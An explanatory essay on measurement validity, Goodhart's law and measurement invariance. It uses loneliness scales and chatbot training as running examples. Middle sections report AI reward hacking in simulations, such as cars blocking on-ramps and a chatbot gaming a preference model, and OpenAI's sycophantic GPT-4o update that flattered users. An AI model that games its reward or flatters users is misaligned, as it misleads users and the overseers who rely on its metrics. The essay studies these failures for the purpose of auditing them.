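# Testing whether measures of human values keep their meaning after AI changes the environment

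## What a proxy measures and how its meaning can change

The UCLA Loneliness Scale is a questionnaire that psychologists have used for decades to measure loneliness. It has twenty statements, such as "There is no one I can turn to". Respondents mark how often each statement is true of them, from "never" to "often", and researchers add the marks into one score. Russell, Peplau and Cutrona published a revised version in 1980 (*The Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale*). A short form keeps eight of the statements, including "I lack companionship" and "People are around me but not with me" (all eight are listed in *The neurocognitive impact of loneliness and social networks on social adaptation*).

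Research on chatbots now uses both forms. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, gave the short form to 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used all twenty items. In 1980, "no one" meant no person. Someone who now talks to a chatbot every night can give the same answer, "never," for several reasons. The talks may have made her less lonely. She may be as lonely as before but now count the chatbot as someone. Or turning to someone may now mean no more to her than getting a quick and friendly reply.

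Nobody can directly observe many of the things people care about. Governments track wellbeing through survey answers, companies track satisfaction through ratings, and AI developers track safety through benchmark scores and incident counts. Developers train AI systems on such numbers, institutions use AI to collect and report them, and AI changes the lives and work they describe. So anyone who relies on one of these numbers has to check whether it still measures what it used to. Most of the methods for doing so come from psychology and education, where researchers had to compare scores across groups and years long before chatbots existed.

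A *concern* is what people care about and want to track, such as not being lonely. A *construct* is the concern as a researcher defines it for measurement, and nobody observes it directly. Fang and colleagues, for instance, define loneliness as the subjective experience of isolation, regardless of how much company a person has. An *indicator* is something that someone observes and records, such as a marked box on a questionnaire or the total score. An indicator becomes a *proxy* when people use it in place of the concern, as when a city renews its contract for a companion chatbot because loneliness scores fell, or a developer trains the chatbot to lower them.

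### Construct validity

A researcher can check a multiple-choice spelling test against dictation, because dictation is a fair sample of the skill the test is meant to measure, but loneliness has no equivalent check. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test in such cases. It argues that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, which together form a *nomological network*. Some of these laws connect constructs with each other, and at least some must connect constructs with things people can observe. To find out whether a test measures the construct, a researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them against data. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct.

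Their illustration is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which counts against ambition. The evidence for the loneliness scale is of this kind. *The revised UCLA Loneliness Scale* reports in its second study that scores correlate with negative mood, willingness to take social risks and the tendency to seek company, but argues that loneliness is distinct from all of these.

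On this view, validity comes in degrees, and Cronbach and Meehl showed how to put rough limits on it. The square of a correlation is the share of variance (the spread in people's scores) that two measures have in common. Suppose a researcher defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and her creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (0.40²) of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, then 36 percent (0.60²) is a tentative lower limit for the share that reflects creativity. The estimate for that share therefore ranges from 36 to 84 percent. Cronbach and Meehl expected this wide range to narrow only as studies accumulated.

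Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the study tested the prediction poorly. All three could apply to the ChatGPT trial. By the end, participants reported slightly less loneliness, but they also socialized slightly less with other people. A simple network in which human company relieves loneliness would predict that the two move in opposite directions. The scale may have started to measure something besides loneliness, or the network may need a new law because a chatbot's company relieves loneliness too. But Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. For a fault of that sort, Cronbach and Meehl advise running a better study before changing either the test or the theory. A researcher who does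 revise one of them then needs fresh data, since the old data suggested the revision and cannot also confirm it.

More data will not settle every dispute, because evidence can bring people to agree only if they already accept roughly the same network. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, so a result that convinces the second that a test is valid convinces the first that it is not. People could now disagree about loneliness in the same way. A chatbot user who marks "never" on an item about having no one to turn to has answered accurately if software counts as someone, but the answer is a measurement error if only another person counts.

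Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, grouped the ways a measure can go wrong into two kinds. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a measure is too narrow and leaves out something important. The three-item loneliness scale that Hughes and colleagues made for long surveys in 2004 is open to this criticism, because all three items come from one of the three clusters they found in the longer scale. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores are affected by something other than the construct being measured. This can push scores down, as when a history test is written in prose that poor readers struggle with, or push them up, as when some pupils already know the passage in a reading test.

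An always-available chatbot could cause both faults in a scale that was sound before. The twenty statements from 1980 do not distinguish human from artificial company, which did not matter when all company was human. And if the construct is isolation from people, access to a chatbot adds irrelevant variance. Messick warned that deciding what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". For example, skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of what American teachers call mathematical power, so a test of that should measure it.

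Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned these ideas into something closer to a working procedure. He treats the use of a score as an argument, a chain of inferences from the answers to a decision, and asks for evidence at each link. Take the city with the companion chatbot:

- Scoring: the marks on the form turn into a number by a sensible rule.
- Generalization: the number would be much the same with other items of the same kind, or on another day.
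- Extrapolation: the number reflects how lonely people are in their lives, outside the questionnaire.
- Decision: a lower number is a good enough reason to renew the contract.

More ambitious claims need more support. A chatbot can leave the first two links intact and break the third, so checking whether people answer consistently would not reveal the problem. The scoring link also needs checking. Kane illustrated his method with a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus, and Messick objected that Kane had not examined how a total score lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Loneliness totals work the same way. If chatbot users drop one point on "There is no one I can turn to" and one on "I lack companionship", and answer the other six items as before, their average on the 1-to-4 scale falls by 2/8 = 0.25. Participants in the ChatGPT trial started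 at 2.22 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so changes in two items alone would lower the average by about a third of a standard deviation, even though answers to "People are around me but not with me" had not changed.

In all three accounts, validity is a property of a score's interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Messick added that scores depend on the respondents and the context as well as the items, so whether their meaning carries over to other groups and settings is always an empirical question. Shepard (2016) thought part of Messick's scheme was a mistake but agrees that researchers should organize validation around particular uses. An indicator can therefore lose its validity even if its wording stays the same. Evidence from 1980, for example, supports an interpretation of a scale for as long as the conditions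 that mattered then stay in place, and people usually find out only afterwards which conditions those were.

### What a change in a score can mean

The best-known classification of changed scores comes from research on organizations, where Robert Golembiewski and colleagues distinguished three kinds of change in 1976, now known as alpha, beta and gamma. *Alpha change* is the ordinary kind, in which the thing being measured has changed and people use the same scale for the same concept. For example, a widower moves in with his sister, and his answer to the item about having no one to turn to goes from "often" to "rarely". In *beta change*, people have recalibrated some of the intervals on the scale. After a month of chatbot replies within seconds, a user whose friend calls back the next day marks "sometimes" for a week that she would previously have marked "never". In *gamma change*, people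 understand the concept differently. For example, they used to take "no one" to mean no person, and now they take it to mean no person and no chatbot.

Education researchers developed a similar idea to explain a puzzling result. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a study by Howard and colleagues of a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the program as beneficial. Howard proposed in 1979 that they had acquired a stricter standard for what counts as dogmatic, which he called a *response shift*. Sprangers and Schwartz later combined his idea with Golembiewski's and applied it to patients' reports about their health. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation and traced it to three causes.

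*Recalibration* is a change in the respondent's internal standard and corresponds to beta change. A patient rates his chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain he can imagine. Then he has a kidney stone. His back hurts as much as before, but he now rates it at 3.

*Reprioritization* is a change in how much the parts of a construct matter to the person. After a car crash that leaves permanent motor damage, relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical functioning does. Suppose the person scores 2 out of 10 for physical functioning and 8 for relationships. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, overall quality of life is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. If the weights are swapped, it rises to 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2, even though neither score has improved.

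*Reconceptualization* is a new understanding of the construct and corresponds to gamma change. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019), in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self-reported psychopathology*, give the example of a patient who sees poor sleep as part of depression only after treatment. They tested 206 psychiatric outpatients for all three causes and found signs of reconceptualization in items on mood and of reprioritization in items on physical and cognitive complaints, but no recalibration.

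Vanier and colleagues prefer to keep the effect apart from its causes. For them response shift occurs whenever the change in the construct does not fully explain the change in the score. In symbols, with ΔY for the change in the score, Δη for the change in the construct and Z for anything else about the person or the circumstances, there is a response shift if

P(ΔY | Δη) ≠ P(ΔY | Δη, Z).

The formula means that among people whose loneliness changed by the same amount, knowing something else about them, such as whether they had a chatbot, still helps predict how their scores changed. This is a failure of *measurement invariance* over time, the condition that people at the same level of the construct have the same distribution of scores whatever their group or the date. A new chatbot may change how lonely someone is and, separately, how she answers questions about loneliness, but under this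 definition only the second change is response shift. A violation of invariance is only weak evidence that the meaning of the scores has changed, since a different order of questions or practice with the form can produce the same pattern.

A response shift is not always a flaw. The back patient's 3 is misleading as a record of pain intensity, but it may be a fair record of how he now lives with the pain. Carlier and colleagues leave open whether the shifts they found bias the evaluation of treatment or are a change in thinking that the treatment was meant to produce. The answer depends on which interpretation of the score someone wants to defend.

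### Five routes by which AI can alter an indicator

Chronic illness and psychotherapy change the person who answers. AI can do that too, and it can also affect the indicator, the activity it measures, and the people or machines that collect the data. AI can change a proxy's meaning in five ways.

- AI can optimize the indicator: a chatbot that its developer trains on satisfaction ratings may learn ways of raising the ratings that do nothing for the users.
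- It can make the indicator cheap to produce, so that a carefully written job application, once a sign of effort and interest, takes a few seconds.
- It can change people's standards, as when users of a tireless and instantly available chatbot come to judge their friends, or their own loneliness, by a different yardstick.
- It can change the concern or the activity itself while the measure stays as it was (*construct drift*), for example when a programmer's job turns from writing code into reviewing it and her employer still counts lines.
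- It can take part in the measuring, by filling in the survey in a respondent's place, scoring open answers or deciding which events go on record as incidents.

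## What happens when an AI system optimizes an indicator

The developer of a companion chatbot can use satisfaction ratings to improve it, either by building many versions and keeping the ones with the best ratings or by training a single version to earn better ratings. Both methods turn the ratings into a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording leaves open how quickly a measure gets worse, and whether pursuing it further does harm or merely stops doing good.

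### Selection alone weakens the correlation

Suppose the developer tries a very large number of versions. Let U be a version's real benefit to its users and P its average rating. The rating also reflects other things, such as flattery or a pleasant voice. If E is their combined effect, then P = U + E. Assume U and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of P is then 1 + 1 = 2, and the correlation between P and U is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

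The developer now keeps the 1 percent of versions with the highest ratings.

- The top 1 percent of a normal distribution lies on average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of P is √2, so the chosen versions have a mean rating of 2.665 × √2 = 3.77.
- U and E contribute equally to P, so on average half of any rating is real benefit. The mean of U is about 1.88.
- The chosen versions all have similar ratings, and the variance of P among them is only 0.19. The variance of U falls much less, from 1 to 0.55. A correlation equals the slope of the regression line times the ratio of the two standard deviations, which gives 0.5 × 0.44/0.74 = 0.30.

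The correlation has dropped from 0.71 to 0.30, but the ratings still mean what they did before. The regression of U on P (the average benefit at each level of the rating) is still P/2, so anyone who knew that rule could have predicted the average benefit of the chosen versions. The correlation fell because the developer's selection removed most of the variation in P. A lower correlation after selection therefore does not prove that an indicator has changed its meaning.

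In practice nobody observes U, so the developer needs an *audit indicator*, a second indicator that played no part in the selection, such as long interviews with a sample of users. This indicator is A = U + F, where F is the interviews' error and is independent of E. Among the chosen versions, A averages 1.88, half the average of P. Some gap between the targeted indicator and the audit indicator is therefore normal. The developer should worry if A falls below the line that related it to P before the selection.

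Suppose one version in a thousand uses a trick: it asks for a rating when users are most pleased with it, which adds 20 points to the rating, P, and nothing to the benefit, U. Across all versions, the correlation between P and U falls only from 0.71 to 0.65. But if the developer keeps the top one in a thousand by rating, nearly all of them use the trick. Their mean rating is about 20, so the old rule predicts a benefit of 10. The interviews would show that their actual mean benefit is 0, the same as for a version picked at random. Without the trick, the top one in a thousand would have had a mean benefit of 2.38.

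### Benign, weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law

The trick does so much damage because it is a rare but huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model, in which a measure equals the goal plus an error, and examines how the measure correlates with the goal among the highest scores. With normally distributed errors, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal (the error has a "heavier tail"), the correlation can turn negative, and pushing the measure higher then damages the goal. For heavy tails, the paper gives a rough limit on safe selection. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of r, one should keep at least a fraction √(1/r² − 1) of the candidates. That is about half of them for r = 0.9 and 14 percent for r = 0.99. Picking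 the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang mostly assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and distinguished four outcomes as the optimization gets more extreme:

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure still correlates with the goal, and the goal rises to its maximum |
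| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but the goal still rises to its maximum |
| Weak | The average value of the goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum |

The chatbot example without the trick is benign because U keeps rising by half as much as P. For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case where the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. The average value of the goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score a candidate must beat and b describes the tail of the error. With b = 3, doubling m cuts this average to a quarter. This would happen with a chatbot if its highest ratings came from people who had given up all other company for it.

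The mathematics cannot determine which outcome a real indicator will have, because that depends on the tails of its errors. Few people have measured these tails, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a reason to expect trouble from AI systems that change their surroundings: feedback between an algorithm and its users can itself create heavy tails. The strong effect appeared in their simple simulation of a recommendation system whose suggestions shift the user's preferences. A test on a fixed set of past data would have missed it, because the preferences in such data don't change.

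### Reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions, to get more reward. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so the reward is a proxy for it. When a system gets a high proxy reward but does badly at what the designers want, this is usually called *reward hacking*.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure how often optimization goes too far. They built thousands of small artificial worlds, scaled the true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and optimized a proxy harder and harder. Their *normalised drop height* is the highest true reward reached during optimization minus the true reward at the end. If the true reward rises to 0.8 and then falls to 0.6, the drop is 0.2. A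 drop occurred in 19.3 percent of the experiments, so by this measure, optimizing an imperfect proxy to the end was usually harmless in these worlds.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a different point of comparison, the *base policy*, which is the behavior that existed before the optimization, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, the fall from 0.8 to 0.6 is not reward hacking if the base policy earned 0.5, because 0.6 is still higher than 0.5.

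One of their tests is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is short commutes for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. With human-like driving the two go together. Cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which let highway traffic race along while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their environments (higher numbers are better, and each row has its own scale):

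| Environment | Proxy | True reward under the base policy | True reward after optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Average speed | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic policy | Leaves out the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Chatbot answers | Score from a small model of human preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 |
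| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing where all plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Evidence that a proxy was valid under the old behavior was thus genuine in every row, and in every row it failed to carry over. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how far such evidence does reach. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

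where r is the correlation under the base policy and χ² measures how far the new behavior departs from the old. If the developer from the earlier example simply keeps the top fraction α of her versions, χ² is 1/α − 1. With r = 0.71 and the top half, the proxy gains 0.80 and the square root is 0.71, so the formula guarantees that U rises by at least 0.13. (With normal errors it actually rises by 0.56.) With the top 1 percent, the proxy gains 2.67 but the square root is 7.04, and the guarantee is gone. U may still rise, as it did above, but the correlation alone no longer gives any assurance of it.

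The formula also suggests a remedy, which is to penalize the system for moving into situations that were rare under the base policy. Policies that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with such a penalty earned more true reward than the base policy in all five environments. The researchers could confirm this only because they had a true reward to check against. Outside a simulation, an audit indicator has to serve as that check.

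### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the reward signals used in training, and that the new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

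Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in a small A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers, who judge a model by spending time with it, reported that its behavior felt "slightly off". None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

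OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial together caused the sycophancy by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept it in check. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes probably made it worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company published no figures, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the votes.

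The A/B test was a poor audit because flattery can raise the indicators it relied on. These included thumbs votes, the same kind of indicator OpenAI had just trained on, as well as users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product. In the notation of the chatbot example, the second indicator A shared its error with P, so the two rose together and seemed to confirm each other. The testers' impressions did not share that error, but they were not quantified, and OpenAI gave more weight to the indicators that were.

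OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction may well be a better proxy, since users can tire of flattery, but it will need its own audit once it is used as a training signal.

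### Audit tests in schools

American education researchers have compared targeted indicators with untargeted ones since the early 1990s. Many states reward or punish schools according to pupils' scores on a state test. The federal government also runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which samples pupils in every state and has few consequences for anyone, so hardly any teacher prepares pupils for it. If pupils have become better readers, both scores should rise. When the state score rises much faster, researchers suspect *score inflation*, a gain in scores larger than the gain in learning.

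The gap of one half in the chatbot example arose because the developer picked versions partly for their lucky errors. A state tests nearly all its pupils each year, so that gap does not apply here. A real improvement should appear in full on both tests if they cover the same skills.

Daniel Koretz of Harvard is the best-known researcher in this field. In Kentucky, one of his cases, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, a national test. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Texas fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test between 1994 and 1998, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. The gap between white pupils and black and Hispanic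 pupils also narrowed on the state test but not on NAEP. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that eighth-grade mathematics scores on New York's state test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as NAEP scores did over a four-year period spanning those years.

Recent gaps are smaller. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) made 628 comparisons of two-year trends between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic, and found that state scores outpaced NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. Since 2015, state scores have risen by an average of 0.029 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores have fallen by 0.018. The paper does not attribute the whole gap to score inflation. Teachers may have taught more of the material that their state's standards require but NAEP leaves out, and better scores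 on that material would be a real gain.

Koretz has also explained how score inflation arises without anyone cheating. A test can only sample its subject. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) distinguishes a skill's weight in the test score from its importance to the conclusion people draw from that score, and describes two ways teachers exploit the difference.

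*Reallocation* moves teaching time to the skills that the test covers. Suppose a mathematics course has four equally important topics and the test covers two of them. Teachers shift their time to those two, and performance rises by 10 points in each tested topic and falls by 6 in each of the others. The test score rises by 10, but mastery of the course rises by only (10 + 10 − 6 − 6)/4 = 2. The pupils did learn the two tested topics, so the error comes from treating those topics as representative of all four.

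*Coaching* exploits details of the test that don't matter outside it. Questions about the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a Massachusetts preparation book advised pupils to memorize the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who memorizes these ratios can answer the question without knowing the theorem.

Matching a test more closely to the standards does not solve the problem of score inflation. Koretz pointed out in Education Week (2008) that some of the worst inflation occurred in Kentucky, whose test followed the state's standards. Inflation requires only that people can predict what the test will contain and that they neglect something else that matters. An AI system can also learn predictable patterns in a test during training, without anyone pointing them out.

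*Educational Measurement*, the field's standard handbook, concludes from this work that validity evidence gathered when little depended on a test is not enough to support using the test for accountability (Fifth Edition, Chapter 16, 2026). Likewise, validity evidence from anonymous surveys should not be enough to support a developer's use of a loneliness scale as a training target.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article by a critic of this research, disputes the explanation. It calls the evidence that high stakes inflate scores "less than abundant" and blames cheating by educators. A comparison with NAEP cannot settle the dispute, because coaching and cheating both raise scores on the high-stakes test without changing NAEP scores. Either way, the gain misleads a parent who wants to know whether children can read, but a state would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

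### Building the audit into the test

Separate audit tests have practical drawbacks. NAEP, for example, covers few grades, skips years, and differs in content from every state's test. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, which place audit items inside the high-stakes test. Some would cover content that the test usually leaves out. Others would ask about familiar content in an unfamiliar form, such as a Pythagorean theorem question whose answer is not a whole number. If pupils improve on the routine items but not on the audit items, the gain is suspect.

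Timing is the main difficulty. If a state includes audit items from the first year, it can put them on the same scale as the other items before any coaching has taken place. But nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have years to notice the audit items. If the state waits, it can aim the audit items at patterns already described in preparation books, but it can no longer scale them before coaching begins. States compare one year with the next by repeating some items, which assumes that these items stay equally hard. Coaching makes the repeated items easier, and the state then records the extra correct answers as growth. Koretz and Béguin suggest preparing several sets of audit items at the start and rotating them, or giving both kinds of items to pupils in another state who never prepared for the test, to establish how hard each item is.

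Koretz and colleagues tried the idea in New York's mathematics tests in three grades. They asked whether the difference between scores on routine and audit items was larger for pupils whom teachers had most reason to coach, above all "bubble students", who had scored just below the passing mark the year before. They compared groups of pupils because the audit items might have been harder, which would produce a difference even without coaching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that bubble students answer 70 percent of routine items and 50 percent of audit items correctly, and other pupils 66 and 52 percent. The differences are 20 and 14 points, and the extra 6 points suggest coaching even if the audit items were harder. In many of the trials the difference was larger where earlier research would predict it, but a number of trials found no such pattern. Two of the three studies gave each pupil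 only a few audit items. The third had more items and large samples, but the researchers had not chosen the items. All three could therefore have missed real score inflation.

Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz as writing in 2020 that this idea and similar proposals "have not affected practice". AI developers could adopt it more easily than schools can. They can hold back whole sets of test conversations, vary the form of the rest, and check after each round of training whether scores on the two groups have risen together.

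### When an audit indicator fails

Selecting on an audit indicator as well as the original indicator improves the selection, but the audit is lost. Suppose the chatbot developer adds the interview scores to the ratings and keeps the top 1 percent on the sum. The mean benefit U rises to 2.18, compared with 1.88 when she used the ratings alone. But ratings and interviews now both average 3.26, which overstates the benefit by half. Because the two averages match, comparing them no longer exposes the error. To learn how good the chatbots are, she must interview new users or find a third indicator.

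Developers can also optimize an indicator without planning to. If a company tests each new model for sycophancy and retrains until one passes, it is selecting on the sycophancy test even though the test is never part of the reward. Using a better indicator doesn't remove the problem. In their chatbot experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large model of human preferences as the true reward, but they did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

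An indicator that nobody targets can still share errors with the one being targeted, as the A/B test did. An AI judge would have this fault if it favored the same long and agreeable answers as the reward model. An untargeted indicator can also be too noisy. Over two years, a single state's NAEP trend is typically off by about 0.047 standard deviations. That is nearly as large as the average gap Reardon and colleagues were looking for, so they could see the gap only across many states. They also found that state scores, once corrected for their average excess and pulled toward the national trend, predicted a state's true NAEP trend better than its observed NAEP trend did. The typical error was 0.033 standard deviations, and 0.027 when they combined both tests. These figures assume that states link their tests from year to year without error. An inflated indicator can still carry information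 if the inflation is fairly steady and someone has measured it.

Effort also affects results. Pupils may not try hard on a test that does not count, and users may rush through a survey that changes nothing for them. Klein and colleagues argued that low effort on NAEP should be about the same every year, so it should not distort trends. That argument would fail for a survey if respondents began using a chatbot to answer it halfway through the study.

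For these reasons, a single audit is unlikely to be enough. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommended using several measures, setting attainable targets and restoring a role for professional judgment. Twenty years later, OpenAI similarly resolved to take its testers' impressions more seriously. But even several audits can mislead if the meaning of their measures has changed. For example, if the developer checks her chatbot's ratings against the UCLA Loneliness Scale, lower loneliness scores may seem to confirm that the chatbot helps users, even if they have only started to count it as someone to turn to.

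## Measurement invariance: testing whether items still work the same way

Researchers can sometimes tell from answers to individual items on a loneliness scale whether chatbot users have become less lonely or have only started to count the chatbot as someone. If users are less lonely, their answers should improve on every item, including "People are around me but not with me". If they only count the chatbot as someone, their answers should change mainly on the items about having someone. Psychologists have turned this idea into a series of statistical tests, which health and survey researchers now also use.

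### The definition and the factor model

With x for the answers, η for the level of the construct and g for the group or period, measurement invariance means that

P(x | η, g) = P(x | η).

The groups can be countries, age groups, or people with and without a chatbot, and some researchers compare people to language models. On a loneliness scale, invariance requires that equally lonely people answer alike, whichever group they are in. The groups' average scores can still differ, since a lonelier group should score higher.

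Nobody observes η, so nobody can check the definition directly. Researchers use a *factor model* instead, which treats the construct as a common cause of the answers to all the items. For each item in each period,

x = τ + λη + ε.

- The *intercept* τ is the expected answer from someone at the zero point of the construct.
- The *loading* λ is how much the expected answer changes when the construct changes by one unit.
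- The error ε covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread question. It averages zero.

Suppose the item "There is no one I can turn to" has an intercept of 2.2 and a loading of 0.6, and one unit of η is one standard deviation of loneliness. People of average loneliness then score 2.2 on average, and people one standard deviation lonelier score 2.8 on average.

Data can contradict this model. If two items have only the construct in common, and the construct has a variance of 1, their covariance (how much they rise and fall together) should equal the product of their loadings. With eight items, eight loadings have to account for 28 covariances. The model also implies that each item's mean is τ + λκ, where κ is the average level of the construct in that period.

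The construct has no natural unit or zero point, so researchers usually set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in the first period and estimate both in the second. To put the two periods on the same scale, they have to assume that loadings and intercepts have stayed the same.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test that assumption in steps and hold more of the model equal each time. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, review the usual sequence:

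| Level | What the researcher holds equal | What a failure suggests | What one can compare if the level holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The items no longer measure the same construct or constructs | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Some items have become more or less closely tied to the construct | How the construct relates to other things, such as age |
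| Scalar | Also the intercepts | People at the same level of the construct answer some items higher or lower than before | Averages of the construct |
| Strict | Also the variance of the errors | Some answers have become more or less noisy | The same as for scalar |

Metric invariance is like two thermometers whose degrees are the same size. Both correctly show how much warmer the afternoon is than the morning, but if one has its zero in the wrong place, nobody can use them to compare temperatures in two cities. Scalar invariance means the zeros also match. A city that wants to know whether its residents are less lonely than last year needs scalar invariance because it is comparing averages. Most researchers skip the test for strict invariance because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, it has no direct bearing on whether averages of the construct are comparable.

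### Deciding whether a level holds

Each step adds restrictions, so the model can only fit the data worse than before. The researcher has to decide how much worse a fit to accept.

The older method uses the *chi-square* statistic, which measures the gap between the means and covariances in the data and those the model implies. If the new restrictions are true, the increase in chi-square follows a known distribution, and an increase that would rarely occur by chance counts as a failure. But chi-square grows with sample size, so in a large survey even a trivial difference leads to a failure.

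Many researchers therefore also look at the *comparative fit index*, or CFI:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀).

Here χ²₀ is the chi-square of a model in which the items are uncorrelated, and df (degrees of freedom) is the number of restrictions in each model. The best possible CFI is 1, and values above 0.95 usually count as good. After simulation studies in the 2000s, researchers adopted the rule that a level fails if the CFI drops by more than about 0.01.

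### A worked example

Suppose a city surveys 500 people before companion chatbots become common and 500 different people afterwards, using eight loneliness items scored from 1 to 4. Four items have a loading of 0.6, four have a loading of 0.3, and every item has an error variance of 0.38. People's average scores over the eight items then have a standard deviation of √(0.45² + 0.38/8) = 0.5.

Residents are as lonely as before, but they now count a chatbot as someone to turn to, so their average scores on "There is no one I can turn to" and "I lack companionship" each fall by 0.4. The scale mean falls by 2 × 0.4/8 = 0.10, which is 0.2 standard deviations, and the city believes its residents have become less lonely.

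The configural model fits both surveys. The metric model also fits, because subtracting the same amount from everyone's answer to an item does not change how that item varies with the others.

The scalar model requires all eight intercepts to stay the same, so only a change in average loneliness, κ, can explain the lower answers. Such a change should lower every item in proportion to its loading. The best compromise is

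κ = −0.4 × (0.6 + 0.3) / (4 × 0.6² + 4 × 0.3²) = −0.20.

This value fits none of the items:

| Item | Loading | Change implied by the scalar model | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no one I can turn to" | 0.6 | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| "I lack companionship" | 0.3 | −0.06 | −0.40 |
| Three other items | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Three other items | 0.3 | −0.06 | 0 |

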